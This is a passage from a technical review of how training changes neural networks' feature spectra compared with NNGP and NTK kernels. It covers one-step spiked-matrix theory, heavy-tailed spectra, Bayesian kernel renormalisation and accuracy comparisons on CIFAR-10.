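| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | s · x and its square |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | s · x, its square and its cube |

The thresholds follow from the sizes of the terms. In the feature Gram matrix, the k-th term has an eigenvalue of order n^(1 − (1 − 2α)k), while the bulk stays bounded. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.3, the first three terms have eigenvalues of order 250, 6 and 0.2, so the cubic term does not stand out from the bulk.

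When n and d are proportional, the random-feature kernel cannot separate quadratic functions from noise. After a step with α above 1/4, however, the square of s · x has its own large eigenvalue.

Later work uses the same decomposition to calculate test errors. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024), the network after one training step is equivalent to a random-feature model whose weights are a random matrix plus a spike. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to deep linear networks and finds that one step adds a low-rank, target-aligned spike to the features of every layer. These spikes lower the test error if the data vary most along a few directions related to the target.

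One-step theory explains the direction of the outlier that Wang and colleagues saw, but not how it formed. For their network, the spiked-matrix threshold implies that a single full-batch step would need a learning rate of several hundred to separate an outlier from the initial weights. The largest rate they used in the four runs was 22, so the outlier must have built up over many steps. They also trained both layers to convergence, whereas the theory describes a single update to the hidden layer, followed by fitting the readout.

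### A decay rate can survive feature learning

People often summarise a kernel's spectrum by how fast its eigenvalues fall. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) show in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* that this rate may be a poor indicator of whether a network has learned features.

They study one large gradient step on a target of the form g(β · x), with n, N and d growing in proportion. The new weights are approximately Gaussian, with a larger variance along β than in other directions. The kernel after the step is therefore close to the old kernel applied to stretched inputs:

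K₁(x, x′) = K₀(Γ^(1/2) x, Γ^(1/2) x′), with Γ = A I + B ββᵀ

A stays close to 1 unless the step is extremely large, and B grows with the square of the learning rate.

For ReLU, every linear function of the input starts with eigenvalue 1/(4d). After the step, the function β · x has eigenvalue (A + B)/(4d), and linear functions along directions perpendicular to β have eigenvalue A/(4d). With d = 1000, A = 1 and B = 30, one eigenvalue rises by a factor of 31 and the other 999 do not change. The top eigenfunction, which depended only on the input's length before the step, also gains a small quadratic component along β.

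Lobo and colleagues conclude that the eigenvalues of both kernels nevertheless decay at the same asymptotic rate. Their theorem bounds each new eigenvalue below by a constant times the old one, and above by another constant times the old one plus an error ε. The second constant may grow as ε shrinks, so the upper bound alone does not determine how the smallest eigenvalues decay. For ReLU in a fixed dimension, a separate argument shows that the rates match. The ReLU kernel scales in proportion to the length of each input, so we can replace the stretched inputs with points on a sphere whose density is within constant factors of uniform. This change in density changes each eigenvalue by at most a constant factor.

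So a decay exponent measured after training can match the NNGP's even though the network has learned the one direction that determines the labels. Comparing the largest eigenvalues, and how well their eigenvectors align with the labels, is a much more sensitive test. In an experiment with d = 300, the test error of a ReLU network with 400 neurons approached that of kernel regression with K₁ as the training set grew, even though K₁ had the advantage of being constructed using β.

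### What heavy tails mean

In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the share of eigenvalues above a level x falls roughly as a power of x, with no sharp upper edge. Several studies have found heavy tails in the weights of networks that generalise well, so heavy tails could be used as a sign of successful training.

Wang and colleagues give two counterexamples. In the first, drawing the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, produces a heavy-tailed feature spectrum before training. In the second, a network developed a heavy-tailed weight spectrum during SGD training but had an R² of −0.48 on test data, which is worse than always predicting the average label.

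They then trained ReLU networks with 2500 neurons on 5000 examples of a target that depends on five directions, with d = 1000. Gradient descent left the weight spectrum unchanged and gave an R² of −0.71. SGD produced one outlier and an R² of 0.45, while Adam produced a heavy tail and an R² of 0.56. The heavy tail consisted of the 100 leading directions of the weights, which were strongly aligned with the five target directions. Another Adam run reached an R² of 0.92, and its weight spectrum had five outliers above a heavy-tailed bulk. The directions of these outliers closely matched those of the target. Alignment with the target seems to matter more for R² than the shape of the tail.

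*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) proposes a random-matrix model of how the tails arise. In this model, training is a noisy search for features that let the readout fit the labels y with small weights. With a single output, the probability of a trained feature matrix M contains the factor exp(−c yᵀM⁻¹y), for some constant c. Here yᵀM⁻¹y is the squared length of the readout weights needed to fit y, so the factor makes matrices with large eigenvalues along y more probable.

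The tail comes from how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other. The eigenvalues of a random matrix without structure are rarely close together, because their joint density contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair. Matrices with more structure have fewer such factors. Hodgkinson and colleagues measure the total repulsion by a number κ. For the NTK matrix of 1000 examples and 10 outputs, κ is 10,000 if the matrix has no structure, but about 100 if its eigenvectors factor into one part for the examples and one for the outputs.

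As κ goes to infinity, the model gives the inverse of a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, whose tail is bounded in the usual case. For finite κ, the upper tail is a power law that becomes heavier as κ falls. At one setting of the model's other parameter, the share of eigenvalues above x falls as x^(−κ/2). Increasing x tenfold then reduces this share by a factor of 100 for κ = 4, but only by a factor of about three for κ = 1.

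They compare this with three other explanations:

- Independent heavy-tailed entries would produce heavy-tailed spectra, but the individual weights of trained networks are not heavy-tailed.
- Random growth and shrinkage over many training steps can also create heavy tails, but again mainly in the entries.
- Power laws in the data can pass into the features. If this were the only cause, all architectures trained on the same data would have the same tail exponent, and they do not.

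The model accounts for a wide range of observed shapes, but it assumes a form for the trained matrix instead of deriving it from gradient descent. Describing a particular network generally requires fitting κ to its trained spectrum, so the model does not provide a proxy computable before training.

Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest that heavier tails indicate a stronger bias and better generalisation. But in their own scaling law for ridge regression on a target with random, independent weights on the features, the test error falls more slowly with n when κ is smaller, which means a heavier tail. Such a target has no preferred directions for the large eigenvalues to align with. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a heavy tail helps only when it contains the target's directions.

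### Infinite width does not restore the match

Widening a network removes the sampling error in its initial features. Whether it also suppresses feature learning depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with the width.

The one-input linear network from the previous section shows the difference. Its Gram matrix has a single entry, the average of the squared hidden weights uᵢ². Suppose this average and the average of the squared readout weights vᵢ² both start at 1, the output starts at 0, and we train both layers to the label y in very small steps.

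If the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢ divided by √N, the trained entry is √(1 + y²/N). Mean-field scaling instead divides the sum by N and multiplies the learning rate by N. The change in each weight then does not shrink as the width grows, and the trained entry is √(1 + y²).

| Neurons | Trained entry, 1/√N scaling | Trained entry, 1/N scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.414 |
| 10,000 | 1.00005 | 1.414 |
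| Infinite | 1 | 1.414 |

These values are for y = 1, and the NNGP value is 1 throughout. For y = 3 the last column would be 3.16. The initial features are the same under both scalings, so the NNGP kernel still describes them correctly at large width. But under mean-field scaling the trained entry depends on the label, so it can't be computed from the input alone.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal-update scaling extends this behaviour to deep networks. It sets the initial weights and learning rates of each layer so that training still changes the features of every hidden layer as the width grows. Its infinite-width limit differs from the NNGP and the NTK and is much harder to compute.

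Wang and colleagues used the 1/√N scaling in all their experiments, so the outliers and heavy tails they saw came from finite width and large learning rates. A mean-field or maximal-update network would change its features even with infinitely many neurons per example. Great width alone therefore does not justify the spectral proxy; one also needs to know how the network was scaled.

### Can a fixed kernel learn features?

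The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that training cannot create new features in these models. In the lazy limit, the function each hidden neuron computes does not change during training. A neuron that detects cars would have to exist already in the random network, which is extremely unlikely, so fine-tuning on a second task has no learned features to reuse. The post extends the argument to networks sampled from the NNGP posterior, since conditioning on the outputs leaves the distribution of the hidden neurons' functions unchanged in the limit.

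In the comments, a reader, johnswentworth, objected that if the output changes, hidden neurons in a deep network should change for the same reason. They do, but only by about 1/√N. johnswentworth also objected that the argument considers one gradient step, whereas training takes many. The original NTK paper proves that the hidden functions stay fixed throughout training, and johnswentworth accepted this.

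The more interesting objection to the post was that features need not be single neurons. Much interpretability research looks at linear combinations of many neurons, and some of these, including the network's output, change by a fixed amount in the lazy limit. The author agreed that such combinations exist but expected nearly all others to stay the same, and was unsure whether the principal components of the features would change.

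The N features of one input form a vector of norm about √N, and lazy training changes that vector by an amount of norm about 1. For a fixed set of inputs, principal components with well-separated eigenvalues therefore change by a relative amount of only about 1/√N. This estimate does not carry over to the proportional regime, where the changes for thousands of inputs can combine into an outlier in the spectrum.

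Another reply was that kernels perform about as well as networks on many tasks, so they may capture everything important. The author cited experiments that compared trained networks with kernel regression using each network's own initial NTK. At standard widths, the kernel's accuracy was lower than the network's by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 points on part of ImageNet. Widening the networks narrowed the gap but did not close it.

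The author weakened the claim about transfer. A fixed kernel can transfer something, because the second task starts from the function learned on the first. But this helps only if the two tasks' labels are correlated in the right way, and reversing the sign of the second task's labels would make it harmful. Johnswentworth had found a study that successfully used NTKs for transfer, but the author read it and found that the researchers had computed the NTK after training the network by SGD, so the kernel had already adapted.

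A fixed kernel can learn the target even though it cannot learn features. With enough data, the NNGP or NTK of a typical nonlinear network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set, but it can need more examples than a trained network. Lobo and colleagues note that in the proportional regime, a network can learn a typical target of the form g(β · x) from a number of examples proportional to d, whereas fixed kernels cannot reach arbitrary precision with that many.

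### Kernels that adapt to the task

If training changes the features mainly by changing the covariance of the weights, the NNGP formula can still be used with a small modification. Its first step uses x · x′, which assumes that the weights vary equally in all directions. Replacing x · x′ with xᵀCx′, where C is the covariance of the trained weights, gives an adapted kernel.

The inputs (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal and have length one. They share a first coordinate, so a target that depends only on that coordinate gives them the same label. The ReLU NNGP matrix for these inputs has eigenvalue 0.66 for the pattern (1, 1), which is equal on both inputs, and 0.34 for (1, −1), which has opposite signs on them. If training raises the variance of the weights along the first coordinate from 1 to 9, the eigenvalues become 4.57 and 0.43. A readout then fits the shared label about 11 times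 as fast as a difference between the two inputs, compared with about twice as fast before training.

Guth and colleagues developed this idea for deep networks under the name "rainbow networks". *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) describes the rainbow analysis as treating each trained layer as a random feature map whose weights have a learned covariance, often of low rank. As the width grows, the layers' kernels become deterministic, as in the NNGP limit. The adapted spectrum can be computed from the covariances, but the network must first be trained to obtain them.

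Dandi and colleagues' own method, Neural LoFi, constructs adapted kernels directly from the data. Starting from the inputs, it repeats two operations for each layer:

1. It forms the average of y z zᵀ over the training examples, where z is the current list of features and y is the centred label. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, along with the direction that has the greatest linear correlation with the label.
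2. It projects the features onto these directions and passes the result through a wide layer of random neurons, which gives the features for the next layer.

The first operation can find structure that a single gradient step misses. For example, if the inputs are Gaussian and the label is x₁² − 1, the average of yx is zero, so the first gradient step has no useful spike. But the average of y x xᵀ has eigenvalue 2 along the first coordinate and zero along the others. The second operation is one step of the NNGP recursion, applied to the selected directions instead of the whole input. This produces a sequence of kernels that each depend on the labels.

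The method also predicts that a feature becomes learnable when its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. With n examples, this noise is of order √(D/n) times the scale of the competing features, where D is the effective dimension of the features that remain. Dandi and colleagues tested the consequences on a target in which about √d hidden variables are quadratic functions of a d-dimensional input, and the label depends on a quadratic function of those variables. A fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while Neural LoFi needs about d^2.5. For d = 100, that is 100 million examples versus 100,000. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples, and informative eigenvalues separated from the bulk.

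The derivation from gradient descent assumes that the initial weights are close to zero, that each layer's are much smaller than the previous layer's, and that the layers train one at a time. Ordinary training violates all three conditions. Neural LoFi is therefore a model of how features might form, and there is no theorem that its kernels match the spectrum of a normally trained network.

Recursive feature machines, a related approach that Dandi and colleagues discuss, first fit a kernel predictor, then measure the directions in which its output changes most and stretch the inputs along those directions before fitting again. Dandi and colleagues expect this method to need as many examples as a fixed kernel on the two-stage target, because the first predictor has to learn something before its gradients are informative.

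### Training only some of the neurons

Between random features and a fully trained network lies a network in which only a fraction P of the hidden neurons can change. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, bound how well such a network can approximate a class of target functions. For one hidden layer of N neurons, the squared error is at most of order

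[ (P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) · N / log N ]^(−α)

Here κ₀ and κ₁ measure how poorly the fixed and trainable neurons, respectively, suit the targets, and α is the decay exponent of the kernel's eigenvalues. If the random weights suit the targets poorly, κ₀ is much larger than κ₁, and a few trainable neurons contribute more than all the fixed ones.

For ReLU neurons with biases, inputs on a sphere in five dimensions, and poorly scaled initial weights, κ₀ is 68, κ₁ is 1 and α is 1.75. In this case, making 4.1% of the neurons trainable achieves 90% of the total reduction in the bound. But the bound is still about 160 times that of a fully trainable network, compared with about 1600 times for purely random features. The transition is smooth, despite its name.

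The trainable neurons in the theorem come from an ideal distribution, and the proof does not show that gradient descent would find them. The experiments did train the neurons, in networks of up to 15 layers, and the training error showed a similar pattern of rapid early gains followed by diminishing ones.

Changing so few neurons barely affects the bulk of the feature spectrum. In a network of 1500 neurons, 4.1% is 61 neurons, and each contributes a rank-one term to the Gram matrix. Replacing 61 of these terms changes the number of eigenvalues above any given level by at most 61. With 2000 examples, that is 3% of the eigenvalues in the histogram, even if the 61 trained neurons contain everything the network has learned about the task.

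## The feature spectrum in Bayesian networks

Whether gradient descent changes the feature spectrum depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. Neither matters in Bayesian training, because the prior, the data and the assumed noise fully determine the distribution of trained networks.

### Sampling from the posterior

A Bayesian neural network combines a prior over weights, usually the independent Gaussians used for random initialisation, with a likelihood that measures how well each network's outputs f fit the labels y. For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the likelihood is proportional to exp(−|y − f|²/2σ²). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalising gives the posterior. The spread of outputs among networks drawn from the posterior measures the uncertainty of their average prediction.

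For most networks the posterior has no usable formula, but a noisy version of gradient descent can sample from it. *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (Naveh and Ringel, 2021) uses full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and adds Gaussian noise at every step. With small steps and enough time, the weights are distributed according to the posterior. Physics papers call the noise variance σ² the temperature. At zero temperature, the network fits every label exactly.

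### Infinite width and a fixed dataset

Let K be the NNGP matrix of the n training inputs and G the feature Gram matrix of one particular network. If the hidden weights are fixed, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance G. Averaging over the readout weights therefore shows that the posterior probability of a set of hidden weights is proportional to its prior probability times

exp(−½ yᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y) / √det(G + σ²I)

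The hidden weights affect this factor only through G. As the width N grows with n fixed, G is close to K for nearly all random networks, so the factor is nearly the same for these networks and hardly changes their relative probabilities. The few networks with a different G cannot outweigh the rest, because the factor is never larger than σ⁻ⁿ. The posterior Gram matrix therefore converges to K, as the prior one does, and in this limit the readout's posterior gives exactly Gaussian process regression with the NNGP kernel.

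This argument fails in the proportional regime, where n and N are of similar size. The logarithm of the factor is then of order n, while the prior probability of a noticeably different Gram matrix can fall as slowly as e^(−cN) for some constant c, so the labels can make such matrices likely.

### One factor for linear networks

In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved the proportional regime exactly for networks with linear activations. They averaged over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the readout. A shorter calculation gives the same result for one hidden layer.

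Suppose all weights have prior variance one. For fixed readout weights vᵢ, the n outputs are a sum of N independent Gaussian vectors, and their covariance is uK, where u is the average of the vᵢ². Under the prior, the probability of u falls away from its peak near 1 as exp(−N(u − 1 − ln u)/2). With negligible noise, the likelihood of the labels is proportional to exp(−n(ln u + r/u)/2), where

r = yᵀK⁻¹y / n

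For large n and N, the posterior concentrates at the value of u that maximises the product of the two, which solves

1 − u = γ(1 − r/u)

Here γ = n/N is the width ratio, which Li and Sompolinsky call α. The number r measures how well the kernel fits the labels. It is close to 1 for labels drawn from the Gaussian process itself, and larger if the labels lie mostly along patterns with small eigenvalues. For r = 2, u is about 1.28 at γ = 0.5 and 1.05 at γ = 0.05. For r = 1, u is 1 at every width.

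The mean and variance of the network's predictions are those of a Gaussian process with kernel uK. The labels therefore affect this kernel only through the scalar u, which multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the shape of the spectrum and the eigenvectors unchanged. Without noise, u cancels from the mean prediction, k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, and only multiplies the variance. With noise, the mean prediction is the same as for kernel K with ridge σ²/u, although the equation for u is more complicated.

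If r is above 1, finite width adds variance and the infinitely wide network has the lowest test error, but if r is below 1, narrower networks do better. Either way, the test error changes smoothly as γ passes 1, whereas the error of a ridgeless readout on random features diverges there. A Bayesian network with fewer neurons than examples can still fit all the labels by changing its hidden weights, provided the input dimension is larger than n.

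With L hidden layers of equal width, the kernel is rescaled by a factor of u^L and the equation becomes 1 − u = γ(1 − r/u^L). For r = 2 and γ = 0.5, the factor rises from 1.28 with one layer to about 1.79 with ten. In general, it tends to r as depth increases, so a very deep linear network rescales its kernel until the labels have about the size that the kernel predicts.

For a network with m outputs, Li and Sompolinsky replace the single factor u with an m × m matrix. Each eigenvalue of this matrix solves its own version of the equation, so combinations of outputs that the kernel fits badly get a larger factor than those it fits well.

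### The spectrum of the features themselves

The kernel uK describes the network's predictions, but it is not the network's feature Gram matrix, which is what matters for the spectral proxy. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues stress in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that the two kinds of kernel coincide only in the NNGP limit.

In the one-layer linear network, its posterior has a simple form. With the readout weights fixed, fitting the labels fixes only one combination of the N neurons' features, the one that the readout computes. The other N − 1 independent combinations keep their prior distribution. Without noise, the Gram matrix is therefore a random one built from N − 1 neurons, plus the rank-one matrix yyᵀ/(Nu). Its average is

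(1 − 1/N) K + yyᵀ/(Nu)

which is the formula that Li and Sompolinsky derive. The rank-one term changes each entry by only about 1/N, but over n examples these changes add up to a shift of order γ/u in the eigenvalue along the labels.

Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 and lie along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 0.5, so that r = 2:

| γ | u | Eigenvalue of uK along the labels | Eigenvalue of the average Gram matrix along the labels |
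|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 1.78 |

In every other direction, uK grows by the factor u while the average Gram matrix stays at its NNGP value (apart from the factor 1 − 1/N), so the features do change shape.

A rank-one term cannot change the bulk, so the posterior bulk is still the Marchenko–Pastur map of the NNGP spectrum, exactly as for random weights. At most one outlier can appear. If all eigenvalues of K are equal, the theory of spiked matrices puts the threshold at

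r > (1 + √γ)² / √γ

which is about 4.1 for γ = 0.5 and 6.7 for γ = 0.05. With r = 2 and γ = 0.5, the bulk reaches up to 1.46 and hides the shifted eigenvalue. With r = 10 and kernel eigenvalues of 0.1, u is 2.5, the bulk ends at 0.29, and an outlier appears at 0.33. So the labels always leave a trace in the average over many posterior networks, but a single network shows it only if the kernel fits the labels badly.

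The change does not affect the mean prediction. If G is the average Gram matrix above, the average inner products between a new input's features and those of the training inputs are GK⁻¹k(x). Kernel regression with these adapted quantities predicts k(x)ᵀK⁻¹G G⁻¹y, which reduces to k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, the original prediction. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) similarly says that, in linear networks, adapting the kernel amounts to an effective rescaling for the mean output.

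In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) give the same formula for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and a zero-mean activation function. They use it to calculate the distance between the average features of two classes. In the example with r = 2 and γ = 0.5, the squared distance rises from 4 under the prior to 7.1 under the posterior.

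Corti and colleagues found that, for 1000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars, this distance rises and then falls as the noise variance increases. The peak shrinks as the network widens and nearly disappears if the labels are random, so they interpret it as a sign of feature learning. They also found that the hidden weights become correlated, by amounts roughly proportional to γ. The network's predictions are still those of a Gaussian process with a rescaled kernel, so good predictions from the rescaled NNGP are not evidence that the features stayed the same.

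### Extending the factor to nonlinear networks

The exact solution depends on linearity, but ReLU neurons resemble linear ones in that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Li and Sompolinsky therefore proposed using the same equation with the ReLU NNGP matrix as K. They had no proof, but with one hidden layer the equation predicted the test error well on a synthetic task and on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, even with about ten examples per neuron. It remained reasonably accurate up to about five layers and failed for deeper networks. It also failed when the number of weights was close to the number of examples, because it did not predict the double-descent peak in the simulated test error.

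*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, 2022) derived the factor for one hidden layer with other activation functions. The likelihood depends on sums of a neuron's outputs over all the training inputs, and a generalised central limit theorem suggests that these sums are approximately Gaussian. The prior distribution of the network's outputs is then a multivariate Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian because it mixes Gaussians of different scales. Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that the result is exact for one layer. Its predictions agreed with the test errors of networks trained by noisy gradient descent on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

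In their experiments on 100 examples and networks with γ = 0.1, finite ReLU networks could do better than infinitely wide ones only on MNIST and only with fewer than three layers. As depth grows, the entries of the ReLU kernel in their networks shrink towards zero, so its eigenvalues become tiny and r eventually rises above 1.

### A condition on the eigenvectors

To handle nonlinear networks, El Harzli and Cuenca Grau write the Gram matrix in terms of its eigenvalues and its eigenfunctions' values at the data. They argue that in the limit the eigenvalues can be drawn independently of the eigenfunctions. If the spectral universality assumption holds, only the eigenvalue distribution matters, and a nonlinear network has the same likelihood as a linear network whose input Gram matrix equals the nonlinear network's NNGP matrix. The equation for u then also applies to nonlinear networks, with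 r computed from the NNGP kernel.

Their Theorem 3.5 states that this happens if and only if the hidden weights can reach every set of eigenvectors. For the given eigenvalues and inputs, any choice of n orthogonal eigenvectors must be the eigenvectors of some network's Gram matrix. El Harzli and Cuenca Grau add that the rule should still be approximately right if the network can reach a large share of the possible eigenvectors. They expect it to fail after a large gradient step, when a spike in the weights restricts the choice. (For several hidden layers, the proof also relies on the depth formula that conflicts with Fan and Wang's.)

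ReLU networks do not meet the condition because their features are never negative, so no entry of the Gram matrix can be negative. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, such a matrix has a top eigenvector with no negative entries. This rules out half of the possible directions for the top eigenvector with two inputs, and all but about one in 10³⁰ with 100 inputs.

Activation functions with bounded outputs also fail. Tanh features lie between −1 and 1, so no diagonal entry of the Gram matrix can exceed 1. An eigenvector concentrated on a single input therefore cannot have an eigenvalue above 1, even if the spectrum contains such an eigenvalue.

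The rule works well in shallow ReLU networks, where it should be useless if its accuracy depended on the share of reachable eigenvectors. It probably works because the restriction mostly affects one direction, the mean that all ReLU features share. In the earlier example of 100 orthogonal inputs and 400 neurons, the off-diagonal entries of the random Gram matrix are 0.159 ± 0.024. Negative entries would be extremely rare even without the restriction, so once the top eigenvector is close to the constant pattern, the other 99 are almost unrestricted.

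Baglioni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The shared mean gives the ReLU kernel a large eigenvalue, which suppresses the contributions to the likelihood where the non-zero mean would matter. The equations in the limit are therefore the same as for a zero-mean activation. They saw small differences only at around 50 examples.

A more basic problem with the proof is that it gives equal weight to all sets of orthogonal eigenvectors. Averaging this way assigns the same likelihood to any two label vectors of the same length, but r depends on their direction. For the 100 orthogonal inputs, r is 0.06 if every label is 1, and 2.9 if half are 1 and half are −1. At γ = 0.5, the equation gives u = 0.56 in the first case and u = 1.49 in the second. Uniformly random eigenvectors cannot produce this difference. It is therefore not enough that the network can reach every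 set of eigenvectors, because how often it reaches each one also matters.

The experiments do not settle the question. In the first, El Harzli and Cuenca Grau tested the linear-width regime, their name for the proportional regime, on two datasets:

- a linear network with 200 synthetic examples of dimension 500
- a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 105 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1.

In both cases, the integral formula for the variance of the predictions agreed with the value from the equation for u. But this compares two theoretical formulas, and neither value came from a trained network.

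The second experiment did involve training, in the sublinear-width regime, where n grows in proportion to N times d, so γ and ψ both go to infinity. Most eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are then zero, and the rule for u no longer applies. El Harzli and Cuenca Grau instead sampled random networks, pooled the positive eigenvalues of the networks' Gram matrices, and put these into the integral formula along with Gaussian eigenfunctions. For a ReLU network with n = 200 and d = 40, they call the match with the trained network's mean and variance reasonable. They trained the network by variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, so errors in that approximation may also affect the comparison. They did not measure the spectrum of the trained features in either experiment.

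The best evidence for a single factor in deep nonlinear networks comes from Baglioni and colleagues. They assume that random fluctuations in a nonlinear network's Gram matrix have approximately the same effect as in a linear network. Each layer then contributes one random factor, and the product of these factors multiplies the whole network's NNGP kernel. In tests on networks of up to about ten layers, with 200 neurons per layer, the predicted test errors on MNIST closely matched those of networks sampled from the posterior (R² = 0.999, pooled over all depths and training-set sizes).

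The theory was less accurate when the depth and the number of examples were both large. Beyond about five layers, the sampler could settle into one of several long-lived states, which makes the posterior harder to measure. Baglioni and colleagues note that their assumption is less accurate for some directions in the space of labels than for others, so the theory can match the test error well without matching every eigenvalue.

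### Kernels that change shape

For deep networks, Pacelli and colleagues had proposed a different rule. They put each layer's factor inside the recursion for the kernel, so a factor in one layer changes the variance of the inputs to the next. This changes the shape for the S-shaped erf activation but not for ReLU, where the factor only multiplies the next layer's kernel. With erf, if two inputs have first-layer variance 1 and correlation 0.5, their correlation after the next layer is 0.466. A first-layer factor of 2 lowers it to 0.444, so the small eigenvalues, which measure differences between inputs, grow relative to the large one. In the theory of Baglioni and colleagues, the shape stays the same for erf too. They consider the earlier arguments for more than one layer unconvincing, although their own rule also rests on an assumption.

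Convolutional networks change the shape of the kernel. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) summarises work by Aiudi and colleagues, who find that a single factor describes a fully connected network, but a convolutional network needs factors that depend on the position in the image. Baglioni and colleagues extend these local factors to several layers. Local factors let the network give some parts of the image more weight than others, which a single factor cannot do.

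Naveh and Ringel had earlier studied a simple case, a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer. Its filters have length S, and it applies the same filters to S separate windows of the input, so the input dimension is S². The target is a network of the same kind with a single filter. At infinite width, the kernel does not reflect that the windows share filters, and Gaussian process regression needs on the order of S² examples. According to their theory, a network with C filters needs a number of examples that grows only as S√C. In their largest experiment, S was 60, so the input had 3600 dimensions, and networks trained on only 650 examples agreed closely with the theory.

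The method expresses the network's mean prediction as Gaussian process regression on a shifted target. The shift depends on the prior's non-Gaussian cumulants and on the network's remaining errors, so one has to solve for the shift and the errors together. The posterior covariance of the training outputs is that of a Gaussian process with kernel K + ΔK, where ΔK also depends on the labels.

Naveh and Ringel found that finite width changed the mean much more than the variance, and the better mean is why the network needs fewer examples. In the single-factor account, the factor changes only the variance when there is no noise. The disagreement probably comes from the architecture, because a fully connected linear network has no shared filter to learn.

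They also looked for the learned filter in the covariance matrix of the hidden weights. When this matrix is averaged over many networks, it contains a trace of the target's filter at any finite number of filters. In a single network, the target's filter produces an outlier above the Marchenko–Pastur bulk only when the number of filters is below a critical value, which was 473 in their example. This outlier is in the spectrum of the weights rather than the features, but the features of the fully connected linear network above had a similar threshold.

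The scaling of the output matters at least as much as the architecture. Under mean-field scaling, the posterior Gram matrix, like the one after gradient descent, differs from the NNGP matrix even at infinite width. For the one-input linear network of earlier sections, with label y and no noise, its single entry tends to

(1 + √(1 + 4y²)) / 2

For y = 1 this is 1.62, while the NNGP value is 1 and gradient descent under the same scaling gives 1.41. For y = 3 it is 3.54.

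*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives the corresponding kernels for deep nonlinear networks. Each layer's kernel depends on the labels, and the inputs to the layer's neurons are no longer Gaussian. On benchmark datasets, the adapted kernels had a lower test loss than the kernels of lazy networks. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that scaling down only the output strengthens the adaptation in every layer, because it increases the error signal that reaches the hidden weights.

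These theories treat every entry of the Gram matrix as an unknown. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, sets up the calculation for one hidden layer. The most probable Gram matrix balances the prior against the labels, and it reduces to the NNGP matrix when the label terms are dropped. With 1000 examples, each layer has about 500,000 unknown entries, while the simpler theory has one unknown factor per layer. Baglioni and colleagues report that the equations are also numerically difficult to solve.

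Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *From Kernels to Features*. In one, training only rescales the kernel, and networks generalise about as well as a Gaussian process. In the other, the kernel also changes direction to suit the data. Test error may not distinguish between them on easy benchmarks. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* notes that a single factor is enough to match the errors of fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where researchers do not expect such networks to learn strong representations.

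Baglioni and colleagues could predict test errors with one factor per layer even under mean-field scaling, when n and N were of similar size. In their theory, the improvement over standard scaling comes mainly from smaller variance rather than a better mean prediction. A mean-field network's test error can therefore be consistent with a rescaled NNGP kernel even though the network's feature spectrum has moved far from the NNGP's.

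## Evidence from trained networks on real data

Most comparisons between the NNGP and trained networks on real data concern accuracy, which is only weak evidence about spectra. A few experiments have measured the spectra themselves.

### Accuracy on images

In 2017, Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 approached the NNGP's as the networks widened. The NNGP was usually more accurate than the networks.

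A much larger comparison followed three years later. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, and computed the NNGP and NTK for the same architectures. The fully connected network had three layers of 2048 neurons. The convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, and either flattened the last layer before the readout or averaged it over positions (pooling). The test accuracies were:

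| Architecture | Network, small learning rate | Network, tuned training | NNGP | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% |

Tuned training means weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping.

Averaging the outputs of 64 networks trained with a small learning rate raised accuracy to about 58%, 67% and 84%. The fully connected networks therefore fell short of their kernel mainly because of random variation between networks. The pooled networks did better than their kernels even without averaging, so they probably learned something the kernels lack.

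The comparison somewhat favours the kernels, because Lee and colleagues tuned each kernel's ridge regularisation but did not regularise the small-learning-rate networks. Switching to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.0%.

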